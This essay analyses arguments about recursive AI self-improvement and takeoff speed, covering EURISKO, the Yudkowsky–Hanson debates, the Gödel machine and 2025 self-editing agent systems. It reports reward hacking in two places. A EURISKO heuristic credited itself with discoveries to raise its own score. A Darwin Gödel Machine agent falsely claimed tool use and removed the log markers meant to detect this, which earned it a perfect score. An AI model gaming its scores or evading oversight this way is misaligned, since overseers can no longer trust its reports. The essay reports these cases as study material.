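EURISKO was much less successful at improving itself. Lenat had stored its main control loop in editable form so that the program could improve it, but he reported that "this has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of how learning works. Smaller edits sometimes helped. EURISKO ran on a version of Lisp, which has a fast test for whether two items are the same object and a slower one for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO found that the fast test was a special case of the slow one and began swapping them in its own code. Most of the swaps were useless or introduced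 bugs, but a few improved the code.

One new heuristic quickly reached a value of 999 on a scale that went up to 1,000. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the rules could edit any safeguard he wrote. In the end he blocked them from editing a small part of the code.

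Lenat also had a good explanation for why the method stalled. AM's early definitions were a line or two of Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produced another sensible concept. As the definitions grew to half a page, most changes produced nonsense. Heuristics were even harder to change usefully, since many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Lenat made progress only when he split each heuristic into many small labelled parts, cutting the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Lenat and Brown likewise argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the way a program represents its concepts is crucial to what it can discover.

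This supports Yudkowsky's idea of a sense for code, since a program that does not understand what a piece of code is for has to make changes blindly, which works only on short pieces. It also shows that a program gains little from access to its own rules if it does not understand them. In one mathematical experiment, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Eleven of them were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

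### What Lenat concluded, and two opposite lessons

Lenat's next project was Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that people would enter by hand. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that large programs took too much labour to build and failed on problems their builders had not foreseen. They had decided that machine learning and automatic programming, though attractive remedies, would not scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Lenat originally meant Cyc to be a knowledge assistant for EURISKO.

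Entering the knowledge took decades. After 35 years of work, Cyc had tens of millions of rules, according to Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021). In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016), Lenat still expected advances in machine learning to be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this history on the Extropians list in September 1998. Yudkowsky had cited EURISKO as a big success. In *Singularity*, Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had ignored the lesson EURISKO's author drew, which was that AI researchers had already found most of the big ideas and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge. Half a dozen insights can't account for most of the progress in AI, because they would fit on one short page, and understanding that page plainly wouldn't make someone nearly as good as an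 expert.

Yudkowsky answered, "Lenat's wrong". He pointed out that the main idea of general relativity fits in two sentences but takes years to understand, so a big insight can be short and still hard to use. He then summed up the central idea of each of several AI programs in a sentence or so. EURISKO's central idea was that heuristics that work in any field can also work on heuristics. He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed when he tried to rely on many small ones.

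The disagreement matters for how suddenly step 3 could happen. An AI that needs one or two major ideas to redesign itself could improve very abruptly once it has them, but if it needs millions of small ones, people would see steady progress and have time to respond. John Clark, another list member, asked what would happen if AIs found the small insights at an astronomically faster rate. Progress could then still be rapid, so Hanson's view would not rule out a rapid rise by itself.

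Lenat was right that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can do much with its own code. Today's language models have that knowledge, which EURISKO lacked. But he was wrong to think that people would have to type it in. Yudkowsky was right to criticize Cyc's method of entering knowledge by hand, but he underestimated how much the knowledge mattered. The general idea of a program that improves its own heuristics was available from 1983, but it did not lead to a better EURISKO.

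In 2002 Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers had hardly reused EURISKO's design, and guessed that this was partly because its code was not public. After Lenat's death, White_Flame and others found the code among his old files in a Stanford archive. Another enthusiast got it to run with almost no changes, so anyone can now check how much of the work the program did.

### Changing what a mind learns and changing how it learns

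EURISKO could change its heuristics fairly well and its control loop hardly at all. Ben Goertzel drew a similar distinction on SL4 in February 2002, using the brain as his example. He described three kinds of self-modification:

1. A brain keeps its basic learning mechanisms but learns better ways of learning and of organising knowledge, as people do.
2. It adjusts the mechanisms as well, for example by adding new neurotransmitters.
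3. It rebuilds itself completely and replaces its neurons with something else.

Yudkowsky replied that the first kind was ordinary learning, and so only weakly self-improving. He thought the other two were strongly self-improving, one by deliberately changing the contents of a mind and the other by changing its source code.

Goertzel thought that somebody could express the distinction mathematically. Christian Szegedy, then at the University of Bonn, was sceptical. Computation is universal, so the first kind of brain can in principle do anything the third can, and they differ only in efficiency. To prove that one kind is better, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks, measure how efficiently each system performs them and show that the slower one could never catch up, which is a kind of proof that computer scientists find extremely hard.

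Szegedy's point was correct, and it makes the line between learning and redesign less sharp than Yudkowsky suggested. A mind with fixed machinery could learn a much better method of reasoning and run it on top of the old one. It could still be far less efficient than a redesigned mind, though. A simulated machine that needs a thousand steps for each step of the original can do everything the original does, but it would take nearly three years to do a day's work. Szegedy's argument removes the difference in principle between learning and redesign, but not the difference in efficiency, which mattered most to the debate because whether a takeoff lasts weeks or decades depends on it.

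### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave self-modification a precise mathematical form in a design he called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky later founded, describes the machine as a rigorous specification for a self-improving AI.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One works on whatever task its owner has set. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the goal, what the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's complete software, including the proof searcher. It looks for a rewrite of this software for which it can prove that

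expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps searching.

Utility here is a numerical measure of success at the goal. When the machine finds such a proof, it switches to the new code. The right-hand side already includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting is not worthwhile. The machine can rewrite any part of its software this way, even the proof searcher. In Goertzel's terms, it can change its learning machinery as well as what it learns.

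The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true. Some good rewrites will also be out of reach, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. The practical problem is worse, as EURISKO's swap of two tests in Lisp shows. A machine might prove that a piece of code still gives the same answers after such a swap, but it could prove that the code runs faster only if it had an exact description of how that version of Lisp worked. One of EURISKO's changes to the slow test sped it up only because the test had a bug that nobody had noticed.

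Most useful changes are even harder to prove beneficial. For example, no one can prove that a new way of choosing research topics will produce more discoveries, because that depends on facts about the world that nobody has written down as axioms. A Gödel machine would not make such a change, even if a week's trial would have shown that it worked. The design therefore shows that safe and fully general self-modification is a coherent idea, but gives little reason to expect it to be fast.

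### Systems that edit themselves today

The systems of 2025 used tests instead of proofs. They differ in which part of an AI system they change. An AI agent for programming usually consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model instructions, tools and a way to run programs. The model has parameters, which its developer trains with separate code.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) changes the scaffold. It starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of every working version. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants, and the agent edits its own code to produce a new version. The system tests the new version on programming tasks. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second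 benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The agents had changed their code to include better tools for viewing and editing files, and to try several solutions and compare them. Many of these changes still helped when the researchers put a different language model into the scaffold. But the model's parameters and the procedure for choosing and testing agents stayed the same. So although the agents were rewriting source code, this is the first kind of self-modification on Goertzel's list.

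It also ran into Lenat's old problem. The researchers had noticed that agents sometimes reported using a tool when they hadn't, so they added markers to the logs to detect this. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, mostly works on programs other than itself. It uses Google's Gemini models to generate changes to a piece of code, scores each version with an automatic test, and starts the next round from the best versions. It found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also made an important calculation in Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

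The second result is a small case of wraparound, since Gemini improved the process that produces Gemini. It also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would start by improving small parts of itself against clear measures that people have chosen. But a 1% saving in time does not make the next model noticeably better at finding such savings.

Changing the parameters is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and then train on them. The researchers rewarded notes that led to better answers later, when the model could no longer see the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% with notes from a model trained this way. It had learned to write better training material for itself, but people had written the training method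 and the model could not change it. It also tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

These systems show that step 3 is possible in a limited form. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Yudkowsky's wraparound both rely on the assumption that a better programmer will be better at improving itself. Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) and found that an agent's own score on coding problems poorly predicted how good its descendants would become. They got better results by judging each agent on its descendants' scores, which showed that some agents with mediocre scores of their own were worth keeping.

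## Why Yudkowsky expected a stall and then a sudden rise

Programs that edit themselves can get better at particular tasks, but step 4 of the argument also requires each gain to make the next one easier to find. In *Singularity Analysis*, his 1998 response to Hanson's symposium, Yudkowsky tried to work out when this would happen. He posted extracts to the Extropians list on 7 September as *Human AI to superhuman*. He predicted that a self-improving AI would get stuck, probably while it was still less intelligent than a person. Once it got past the obstacle, it would improve so quickly that it would be well above human level before it stopped again.

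### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky's model has three quantities. Power is the AI's raw computing power. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI's code gets out of that power. Intelligence is harder to define, and in a message to Hanson later that month, Yudkowsky suggested focusing on the ability to write code, which people can at least measure with particular programming tasks.

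Computing power and efficiency together determine intelligence, so an AI that makes its own code more efficient becomes more intelligent and can then improve its code further. If an AI finds a way to do its current thinking with half the computing power, it can use the other half to search more widely, which may lead it to another saving. Yudkowsky treated computing power as constant in the short run, because a young AI would not know how to design better chips and would have to wait for them to improve under Moore's law, like everyone else.

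The AI hits a bottleneck when extra intelligence hardly improves its efficiency any more, and the gains shrink to nothing. It might still get past it by brute force, for example by searching ten times as widely while running at a tenth of the speed. But that might not be enough if the problem lies in its basic design.

Yudkowsky called the opposite case the Transcend Point, where each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another, and the gains stay large enough to keep the process going. Beyond that, he expected a Singularity Point, where the AI could also increase its own computing power. It might do this through nanotechnology, which builds machines molecule by molecule. He wrote that people disagreed about whether growth would then continue forever, become infinite in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence.

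### The loop in numbers

Yudkowsky described the loop mostly in words. As a reconstruction in symbols, let P be power, E efficiency and I intelligence, with

I = F(P, E) and E = G(I).

Keep P constant, and suppose that the programmers raise the AI's intelligence by an amount g. The AI uses this to make its code more efficient, which raises its intelligence by a further amount, k times g. The number k is the product of two rates: how much efficiency the AI gains per unit of intelligence, and how much intelligence it gains per unit of efficiency. If k stays the same in every round, the total gain is

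g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

This adds up to g / (1 − k) if k is less than 1, and has no limit if k is 1 or more. For a first gain of 10 points, the totals are:

| k | Total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 100 points |
| 0.99 | 1,000 points |
| 1 | No limit, with 10 points in every round |
| 1.1 | No limit, with more than 1,000 points in the fiftieth round alone |

A bottleneck is a low k, and the Transcend Point is where k reaches about 1. The table also shows why there might be little warning. If programmers slowly raised k from 0.5 to 0.9, the total gain from each 10-point improvement would grow from 20 points to 100, which is useful but manageable. Raising k by another 0.1 would remove the limit on that gain.

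Yudkowsky did not think that the gains would go on forever on the same hardware. In a message to Hanson, *AI big wins* (1998), he wrote them as a series. If C is how much more intelligent an AI can make itself at its present level, the successive gains are

C(I), C(I + first gain), C(I + first gain + second gain), …

Yudkowsky expected the sum to be finite. A small sum would mean a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. The important question was whether the AI would end up intelligent enough to design nanotechnology, which would give it far more power. He thought it would if it started with the ability to design program architectures and a speed of ten trillion operations a second, the figure Gingell later gave for the whole brain.

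### Why he ruled out steady progress

The day after posting the extracts, Yudkowsky told Hanson that a seed AI's progress would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He said it would improve slowly only if people intervened or added computing power. He allowed that a slow enough AI might go through a snap slowly, while people watched.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that an AI cannot keep gaining from the same method. He compared this to an old joke about compressing all of Usenet, the Internet's discussion groups, to one byte by running the compression program repeatedly. If an optimization gives a small gain, the next attempt will probably give nothing, because the AI is using much the same method. But if an optimization frees a lot of computing power, the AI will probably redesign itself in a major way and find another large gain.

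This works for a single trick, but programmers usually have many unrelated ones. Hanson replied that an AI would have a whole list of ideas and would try the easiest first. Yudkowsky accepted this for an AI of constant intelligence, but argued that each jump in intelligence would give the AI a new list. If it could not think of a new list, it had hit a bottleneck.

Another reason was the difference in speed between people and machines. Yudkowsky imagined programmers building and running a series of AIs. Each would either achieve everything it could within a few hours or get stuck on work that would take it centuries, and the programmers would then add some abilities and try again. He thought it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if a machine's progress looked slow and steady to people.

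He also mentioned an exception. Progress at human speed would not be a coincidence if programmers were unable to work on anything that happened much faster or slower. This exception has turned out to be important. Developers choose how large a model to train and for how long, and they choose training runs that finish within months because they need the results. When computers become faster, developers usually train a larger model rather than train the old one more quickly.

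Human science is an obvious counterexample, since it has improved fairly steadily for centuries. Yudkowsky replied that science has many uninspired people, some competent ones and an occasional genius, so no breakthrough keeps building on itself and no obstacle lasts forever. A single AI, he argued, would have only one level of intelligence. He asked Hanson to imagine that all physicists had the same brainpower. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravity until all of them were as smart as Newton, and they would then stay at that level until they all became as smart as Einstein.

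Yudkowsky admitted that an AI need not be so uniform, and developers have since found reasons to avoid uniformity. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, keeps an archive of different agents, so it resembles his picture of science more than his society of Newtons.

He also appealed to evolution. In the fossil record, many species stay the same for a long time and then change quickly, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. He thought the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, was a similar case. Someone on the list replied that the environment may simply change a hundred times as fast at some times as at others. Evolution would then speed up and slow down while still taking only small steps. The fossils therefore do not show that a single improvement can set off a long series of others.

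Progress in AI since then has looked much steadier than the stalls and sudden jumps Yudkowsky expected. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation Forethought, the length of routine computer tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. But people have done most of the work and kept adding computing power, and Yudkowsky had said that slow progress could happen in those ways. The record is therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do by itself.

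### The last obstacle, and what more hardware would do

Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be understanding architecture, meaning which parts a mind has and how they work together. Until an AI understood this, it could only make its existing parts faster, but then it could give itself new abilities or write a better AI from scratch. He saw some support for this in EURISKO, whose acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new fields for itself. But he attached "no great force" to the claim that no other bottleneck would follow.

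Yudkowsky was more confident that bottlenecks in general would give way. In February 1999, he wrote that a mind of constant intelligence may run out of ideas, but that a very slight increase in intelligence overcomes most major bottlenecks. He admitted that he knew this only from a short range of intelligence around the human level, and that he assumed it held everywhere else because he had no better-supported alternative.

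More hardware could help an AI past a bottleneck or prevent one. Yudkowsky thought the Transcend Point almost certainly required a minimum amount of computing power. A superintelligence might write a self-improving mind that ran on a Mac Plus, a home computer from 1986, but he doubted that any human or seed AI could. Between a Mac Plus and unlimited computing power, some amount of hardware could produce a bottleneck at almost any point.

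He also thought a badly written first AI could make the rise more sudden. Such an AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain just to be crude and barely conscious. It might take up a tenth of the Internet of 2018 and still run extremely slowly. But if it then learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, it would need only 1% of that hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence, and could use the other 99% for further improvements.

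### Whether it could stop at the human level

Max More's doubt that a human-level AI would quickly become superhuman fits this model well, since the level that nearly all people share could be a bottleneck for every kind of mind. Yudkowsky's own "Algernon's law", named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, supported More. It holds that any simple way of greatly increasing human intelligence must have had some evolutionary disadvantage, or it would already have evolved. Yudkowsky wrote that More's hypothesis "begins to sound almost inevitable" in light of this law.

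Yudkowsky answered that people do not wire their own brains, which in this model means they have never been through the loop. In the notation of the reconstruction, k is close to zero for humans at any level of intelligence, so self-improvement cannot have run out at the human level. A different process wires the brain. It may have hit its own bottleneck, which Yudkowsky suspected was also architecture.

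Yudkowsky also thought that people would be much more intelligent if they had more neurons for particular abilities, and that brains had stopped growing because they needed too much energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. He said that the claim about neurons was based on his personal observations and would need experiments to prove, so it should not be relied on heavily. But the brain's need for energy is a good example of a limit that applies to animals and not to minds in general.

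Yudkowsky then described how an AI could get stuck at the human level. Human programmers might be better than genes at designing minds, and might produce an AI that needed only a tenth of the brain's computing power to match a person. That AI would have no spare hardware, and might be unable to make its code more efficient than its makers had. With exactly the right mix of intelligence, efficiency and power, it could stay at the human level "for years, through two or three additional doublings of power". At eighteen months per doubling, that is three to four and a half years. He thought ten years was the upper limit, but did not explain why.

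This is a large concession. If an AI spent ten years at the human level and then became far superhuman in a week, people would still have ten years to study it and prepare, as they would in a soft takeoff.

### The coincidence argument

By 2002, Yudkowsky had a more general argument against a stop at the human level. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, he argued that an AI could improve in several independent ways, such as through better code or more hardware. It would stay at the human level only if all of them stopped working at exactly that point, which he considered too much of a coincidence.

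He also explained why the human level seems special to us. Our ancestors became more intelligent until they crossed the minimum needed for rapid cultural growth, and soon afterwards some of them were writing about the evolution of intelligence. We are the first species able to ask how intelligence evolved, so we should expect to be just above that minimum, however high the maximum is. Even if evolution had reached a limit with neurons, programmers working with transistors would be unlikely to face the same limit.

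This is a strong argument against a natural limit at the human level, but an AI could slow down there for reasons other than coincidence. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists gaps in training data among what could end an intelligence explosion early. Much recent progress has come instead from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. In fields without such checks, performance may level off. Models could therefore far surpass people in mathematics but stay near the human level for a long time in work that only people can judge.

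Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to be uneven compared with a person's, and current AIs, which are strong at logic and weak at vision, have proved him right. This supports his claim that AIs would not settle at human equivalence, since no current AI has a human balance of abilities. But the unevenness is a problem for his model, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. An AI can be past the Transcend Point in one kind of work and stuck in another, and it may need the second kind to build the next AI.

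The coincidence argument is also about where an AI would stop, not how fast it would rise. An AI that improves slowly for fifty years will pass the human level without stopping, but may spend twenty of those years close to it. Yudkowsky needed his argument about self-improvement to conclude that an AI would pass the human level quickly. He illustrated that argument with a ladder and a row of dominoes.

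In 1998, Yudkowsky sent Hanson a version of the ladder analogy in which each rung gives the climber longer arms. The climber will get to the top if its arms always grow enough to reach the next rung. But if it can't reach a rung on the fourth try, it will almost certainly not reach it on the sixteenth, and has to hang there until a person gives it a boost. By 2002, Yudkowsky had replaced the rungs with vantage points, from each of which the climber may or may not see enough improvements to get to the next.

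The dominoes illustrate the difference between one improvement and everything it sets off. Pushing over one domino may knock over two more or the whole row, depending on their arrangement. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* already listed a section on "domino enhancement" in its table of contents in September 1998.

Both images explain well why a small cause could have a very large effect, but neither shows how long this would take. A row of dominoes falls in the same order whether each one takes a second or a year, and a climber can reach the top of a ladder slowly. With a k of 1.1, the size of the gains doubles about every seven rounds, which takes seven hours if each round lasts an hour and seven years if each lasts a year. Yudkowsky admitted in 2002 that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur" once an AI could keep improving without people.

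### Between flat and vertical

Yudkowsky's argument for sharp changes also had a mathematical version. He told Hanson that if a quantity y improves at a rate that depends on its own level, so that

dy/dt = f(y),

then for any reasonable function f the curve is either flat or sharp. This is wrong. If f(y) is the square root of y, for example, y grows roughly with the square of time, which is neither. Hanson made the general point on 25 September 1998. If returns diminish, growth is slower than exponential, and even if they increase, it can be very slow for a long time.

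Hanson had made a similar objection the day before to an equation that Yudkowsky thought realistic, in which technology T improves at a rate of e^T and so reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson replied that the equation needs constants, and that substantial growth could still take centuries depending on their values. Suppose that T starts at zero and improves at a rate of 0.001 × e^T per year. It becomes infinite after 1,000 years, but it grows slowly for most of that time. After 900 years it has reached only 2.3 and is improving by 0.01 a year.

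The series with k also has intermediate cases. There is no reason for k to stay constant, since some kinds of improvement will run out and others will open up. Suppose that the first gain is 10 points, and that k starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.01 each round. Each of the first 21 gains is between 10 and 17 points. The gains then shrink, and the total levels off at about 364 points, or 36 times the first gain. If a round takes a year, progress is fairly steady for two decades before it slows.

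A total can grow without limit and still grow slowly. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum eventually passes any given number, but it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies another gap in the reasoning from equations of this kind. The equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. The paper calls this delay the generation time. If the delay cannot fall below some minimum, it has the same effect as the chip factory in the example of doubling speeds, and growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be extremely fast, since an AI that doubles its ability every month becomes 4,096 times as capable in a year.

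In one plausible course from the analysis, growth begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage. It speeds up as AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generation time, continues at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time cannot fall any further, and finally levels off. The rise is rapid, but the AI does not have to get stuck first, and people could see the acceleration as it happened.

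Whether progress looks steady or sharp also depends on how one measures it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. The value of k depends on the scale too. If the odds double every round, each gain in the odds is twice as large as the last and k is 2, but on the Elo scale every gain is the same size and k is 1. Nobody can test Yudkowsky's prediction without first choosing a scale, which he never did.

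### "Hard Takeoff" and the keyhole

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2008 in "Hard Takeoff", a blog post in his collected debate with Hanson. His basic model had changed little in ten years. He compared human progress to collecting a constant return on a bond and self-improvement to reinvesting the interest. He wrote that when an AI's improvements feed back into the process that produces them, that process should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid rise. Anything in between would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, a narrow range of possibilities he called the soft takeoff "keyhole".

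He had earlier described the last obstacle as understanding architecture. He now wrote, more specifically, that the AI had to be able to do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard university textbook on the subject. He expected the real acceleration to begin at that point, though it might already have started in a weaker form.

A reader called luzr objected that Yudkowsky still imagined a mind written mostly in code. In luzr's view, the code of a working AI would probably be short and already well optimized, and the mind would be a huge network of learned numbers that the AI might be unable to understand or reorganize. Today's language models fit that description well. As luzr acknowledged, the AI could still build a better successor, so the objection applies more to an AI editing itself than to the intelligence explosion as a whole.

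Yudkowsky also gave a new example of the effect of extra hardware. An AI running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if its software uses the extra power so inefficiently that the work goes only ten times as fast, the changes will take five years. Every later improvement also runs on the larger machine and so has a greater effect. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, where the atoms behave as before but the chain reaction can become self-sustaining. In the series, more computing power can raise k from below 1 to above 1.

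These possible jumps and obstacles made him doubt that any mathematical model could predict the course of a hard takeoff, so he made only the qualitative prediction that it would happen. Another reader, Phil, thought this undercut the prediction, because if nobody can calculate the course of the process, nobody can say that it might take an hour or a day but not six months. Phil thought the right conclusion might be "I don't know what will happen".

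Yudkowsky replied that Phil had confused predicting an exact outcome with estimating the size of a target. Someone who can't predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go can still estimate the size of the keyhole, the region of space it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that progress at a human pace was a similarly small target, because most possible speeds are much slower or much faster.

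The distinction is correct, but it helps only if one can estimate the size of the keyhole. Suppose that the rise from human to far superhuman intelligence could take anywhere from an hour to 1,000 years, and that each tenfold range of times is equally likely. The chance of a soft takeoff, lasting between one and fifty years, is then about one in four. A wider range of possible times would lower that chance, but a soft takeoff would still be far from extraordinary.

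Phil also argued that human speeds are more likely than a random choice of speed would suggest, because people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and would keep making parts for it afterwards. Yudkowsky had mentioned this exception to Hanson in 1998, and it is the best objection to the keyhole argument. The process starts at a human pace, so the question is how quickly it can exceed it.

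Measurements may not settle in advance whether an intelligence explosion will happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the outcome depends on the returns at every level the AI will pass through, including levels nobody has observed. Increasing returns today are some evidence for an explosion, and diminishing returns some evidence against one, but either could change as the AI improves. The paper therefore recommends also tracking how the returns are changing and how far developers can shorten the time between AI generations.

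## Whether improvements get harder faster than the improver gets smarter

In his contribution to the 1998 symposium, Robin Hanson suggested that people who expect an explosion imagine a single engineer whose task is to redesign itself to be 1% smarter. When it succeeds, it starts on the next 1%. They assume that a smarter engineer does any mental task faster, and that this task never gets harder. Under those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time, but Hanson objected to the second assumption.

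### The 1% task in numbers

Hanson gave no figures, but suppose that the first step takes a week. If the difficulty stays constant, an engineer that is 1% smarter needs only 1/1.01 of the time for the next step, and all the steps together take

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 weeks.

It takes about 70 steps to double the engineer's intelligence. The first doubling therefore takes about 51 weeks, the second 25 and the third 13. The results change a lot if each step is a little harder than the last:

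| Rise in difficulty per step | First doubling | Second doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 weeks | 25 weeks | Infinite after 101 weeks |
| 0.5% | 59 weeks | 42 weeks | Infinite after 202 weeks |
| 1% | 70 weeks | 70 weeks | Exponential growth |
| 2% | 100 weeks | 200 weeks | The same amount added every 100 weeks |

With a 1% rise, the extra difficulty cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a week. With a 2% rise, the engineer keeps improving, but every 100 weeks it gains only as much intelligence as it had at the very beginning.

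A rise of 0.5% in difficulty still allows an explosion, because the engineer improves faster than the task gets harder. Hanson therefore needed to show that improvements get harder at least as fast as the improver gets smarter.

### Evidence that the easy gains come first

Hanson's general reason was that people make the easiest improvements first and then run out of them. For example, schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so further schooling eventually adds less and less to what a person can produce. Students therefore don show runaway growth, even though they get smarter as they learn and also learn how to learn.

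Factory workers also improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Their progress typically follows a power law, in which each doubling of total output cuts the time per item by the same percentage. If the cut is 20% and the first item takes 100 hours, the second takes 80 and the fourth takes 64. After a thousand items, the workers have to make another thousand to cut the time by another 20%.

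Hanson's other two examples were larger. One was the Flynn effect, the great rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century, which he attributed to better ways of thinking and teaching. A smarter population should be better at finding such ways, yet scores rose at a steady rate. The other was computers, which had made engineers much more effective for decades without speeding up Moore's law. Hanson wrote that the engineers' design tasks got harder as the engineers got smarter.

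The chip example is the best of these because it contains a real loop. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on the previous ones, and chips improved at a steady rate of doubling, as the 1% task predicts if difficulty and ability rise together. But the loop was weak because computers took over only calculations and drawing. People still had to think of the new designs, and companies kept hiring more engineers. The example therefore couldn't show what would happen if computers also did the thinking.

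We can learn less from schooling and factory work. Mastering algebra does not make a student's brain faster at learning in general, and a worker who assembles engines more quickly does not use that skill to redesign the worker. Both examples are good evidence that easy gains come first, but in both, the gains do too little to improve the learner's ability to make further gains.

### The dispute over comparisons

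Yudkowsky gave roughly this reply on 8 September 1998. He wrote that when evolution improves people, "B" is optimizing "A", whereas a seed AI would be optimizing itself, with "C" optimizing "C". Even if people took control of their own genes, so that each side improved the other, he thought events would unfold very differently than with a seed AI.

Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his conclusions on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He thought nature contained no self-enhancing intelligence to compare his design with.

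But he did use comparisons when they helped his case. He argued that evolution and AI research both advance by breakthroughs, with long periods of little progress in between. If progress is uneven even without feedback, he saw no reason to expect it to be smooth once a system improves itself. He added that writing, printing and other aids to intelligence had each sharply sped up further progress.

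Two days later, Yudkowsky cited a new theory by the biologist Orr that species adapt through a few mutations with large effects and far more with small ones. This supports Hanson at least as well as Yudkowsky, since Hanson had said that big, easy improvements are rare and that most growth comes from many small ones.

Hanson's best counterexample was culture. A culture can change itself by choosing what its adults teach the young, and he thought that made cultures as "self-enhancing" as anyone could want. He also pointed out that the great breakthroughs of the past raised the rate of growth without causing a sudden jump in level. The Cro-Magnons, for example, did not become a hundred times as numerous within a few years. History therefore gives some reason to expect faster growth in future, but little reason to expect godlike AIs within weeks.

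Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had produced more culture and larger populations. But their intelligence did not speed up evolution or directly increase itself, so there was no loop. He was right about the biology. Culture is a harder case for his argument, because people invented writing and schools and then used them to think better, which is a loop, though a slow one in which their brains stay the same.

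On 17 September, Hanson tried to settle which comparisons were allowed. He listed about ten candidates, including the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, scientific progress and particular learning programs. If none of them was relevant, he wanted a concise statement of the theory and some idea of what could support it.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to go very quickly from about five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence, but he said that only people with technical knowledge could understand why. Hanson replied the next day, in another message headed *Singularity*, that he had enough technical background to follow the reasons, but that Yudkowsky had to define "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" to make a technical argument. He also found it unclear what a billion times human power meant, since machines were already that much faster than people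 at arithmetic. He suggested measuring intelligence by the income it could earn from solving real problems.

Hanson's demand was fair, and Yudkowsky never met it with numbers. But they were partly arguing about different quantities: how quickly the next improvement becomes harder to find, and how much each improvement speeds up the search. People can measure the first in a field where nothing improves itself, such as a factory or a laboratory of human researchers, but they need a working self-improvement loop to measure the second. Yudkowsky's distinction between A, B and C is therefore a good reason not to copy the growth curve of schooling or evolution, though those cases are still evidence about how quickly improvements get harder to find.

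### Thorstad on the rising cost of ideas

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require very fast growth in intelligence to continue through many rounds of improvement, and he argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not given nearly enough evidence that it would.

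Like Hanson, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, and chips are again the main example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The eighteenfold increase was small compared with the improvement in the chips. Doubling every two years for about 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by more than two million. In terms of the 1% task, difficulty rose by only about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in the chips. Because chip designers were people, their productivity did not rise in proportion to the chips. If it had, Moore's law would have accelerated dramatically.

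Thorstad replies that intelligence grows much more slowly than the power of the hardware it runs on. In chess and Go, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in playing strength. A machine with two million times as many transistors is not two million times as intelligent, so its ability to find new ideas may not keep up with the growing difficulty of finding them.

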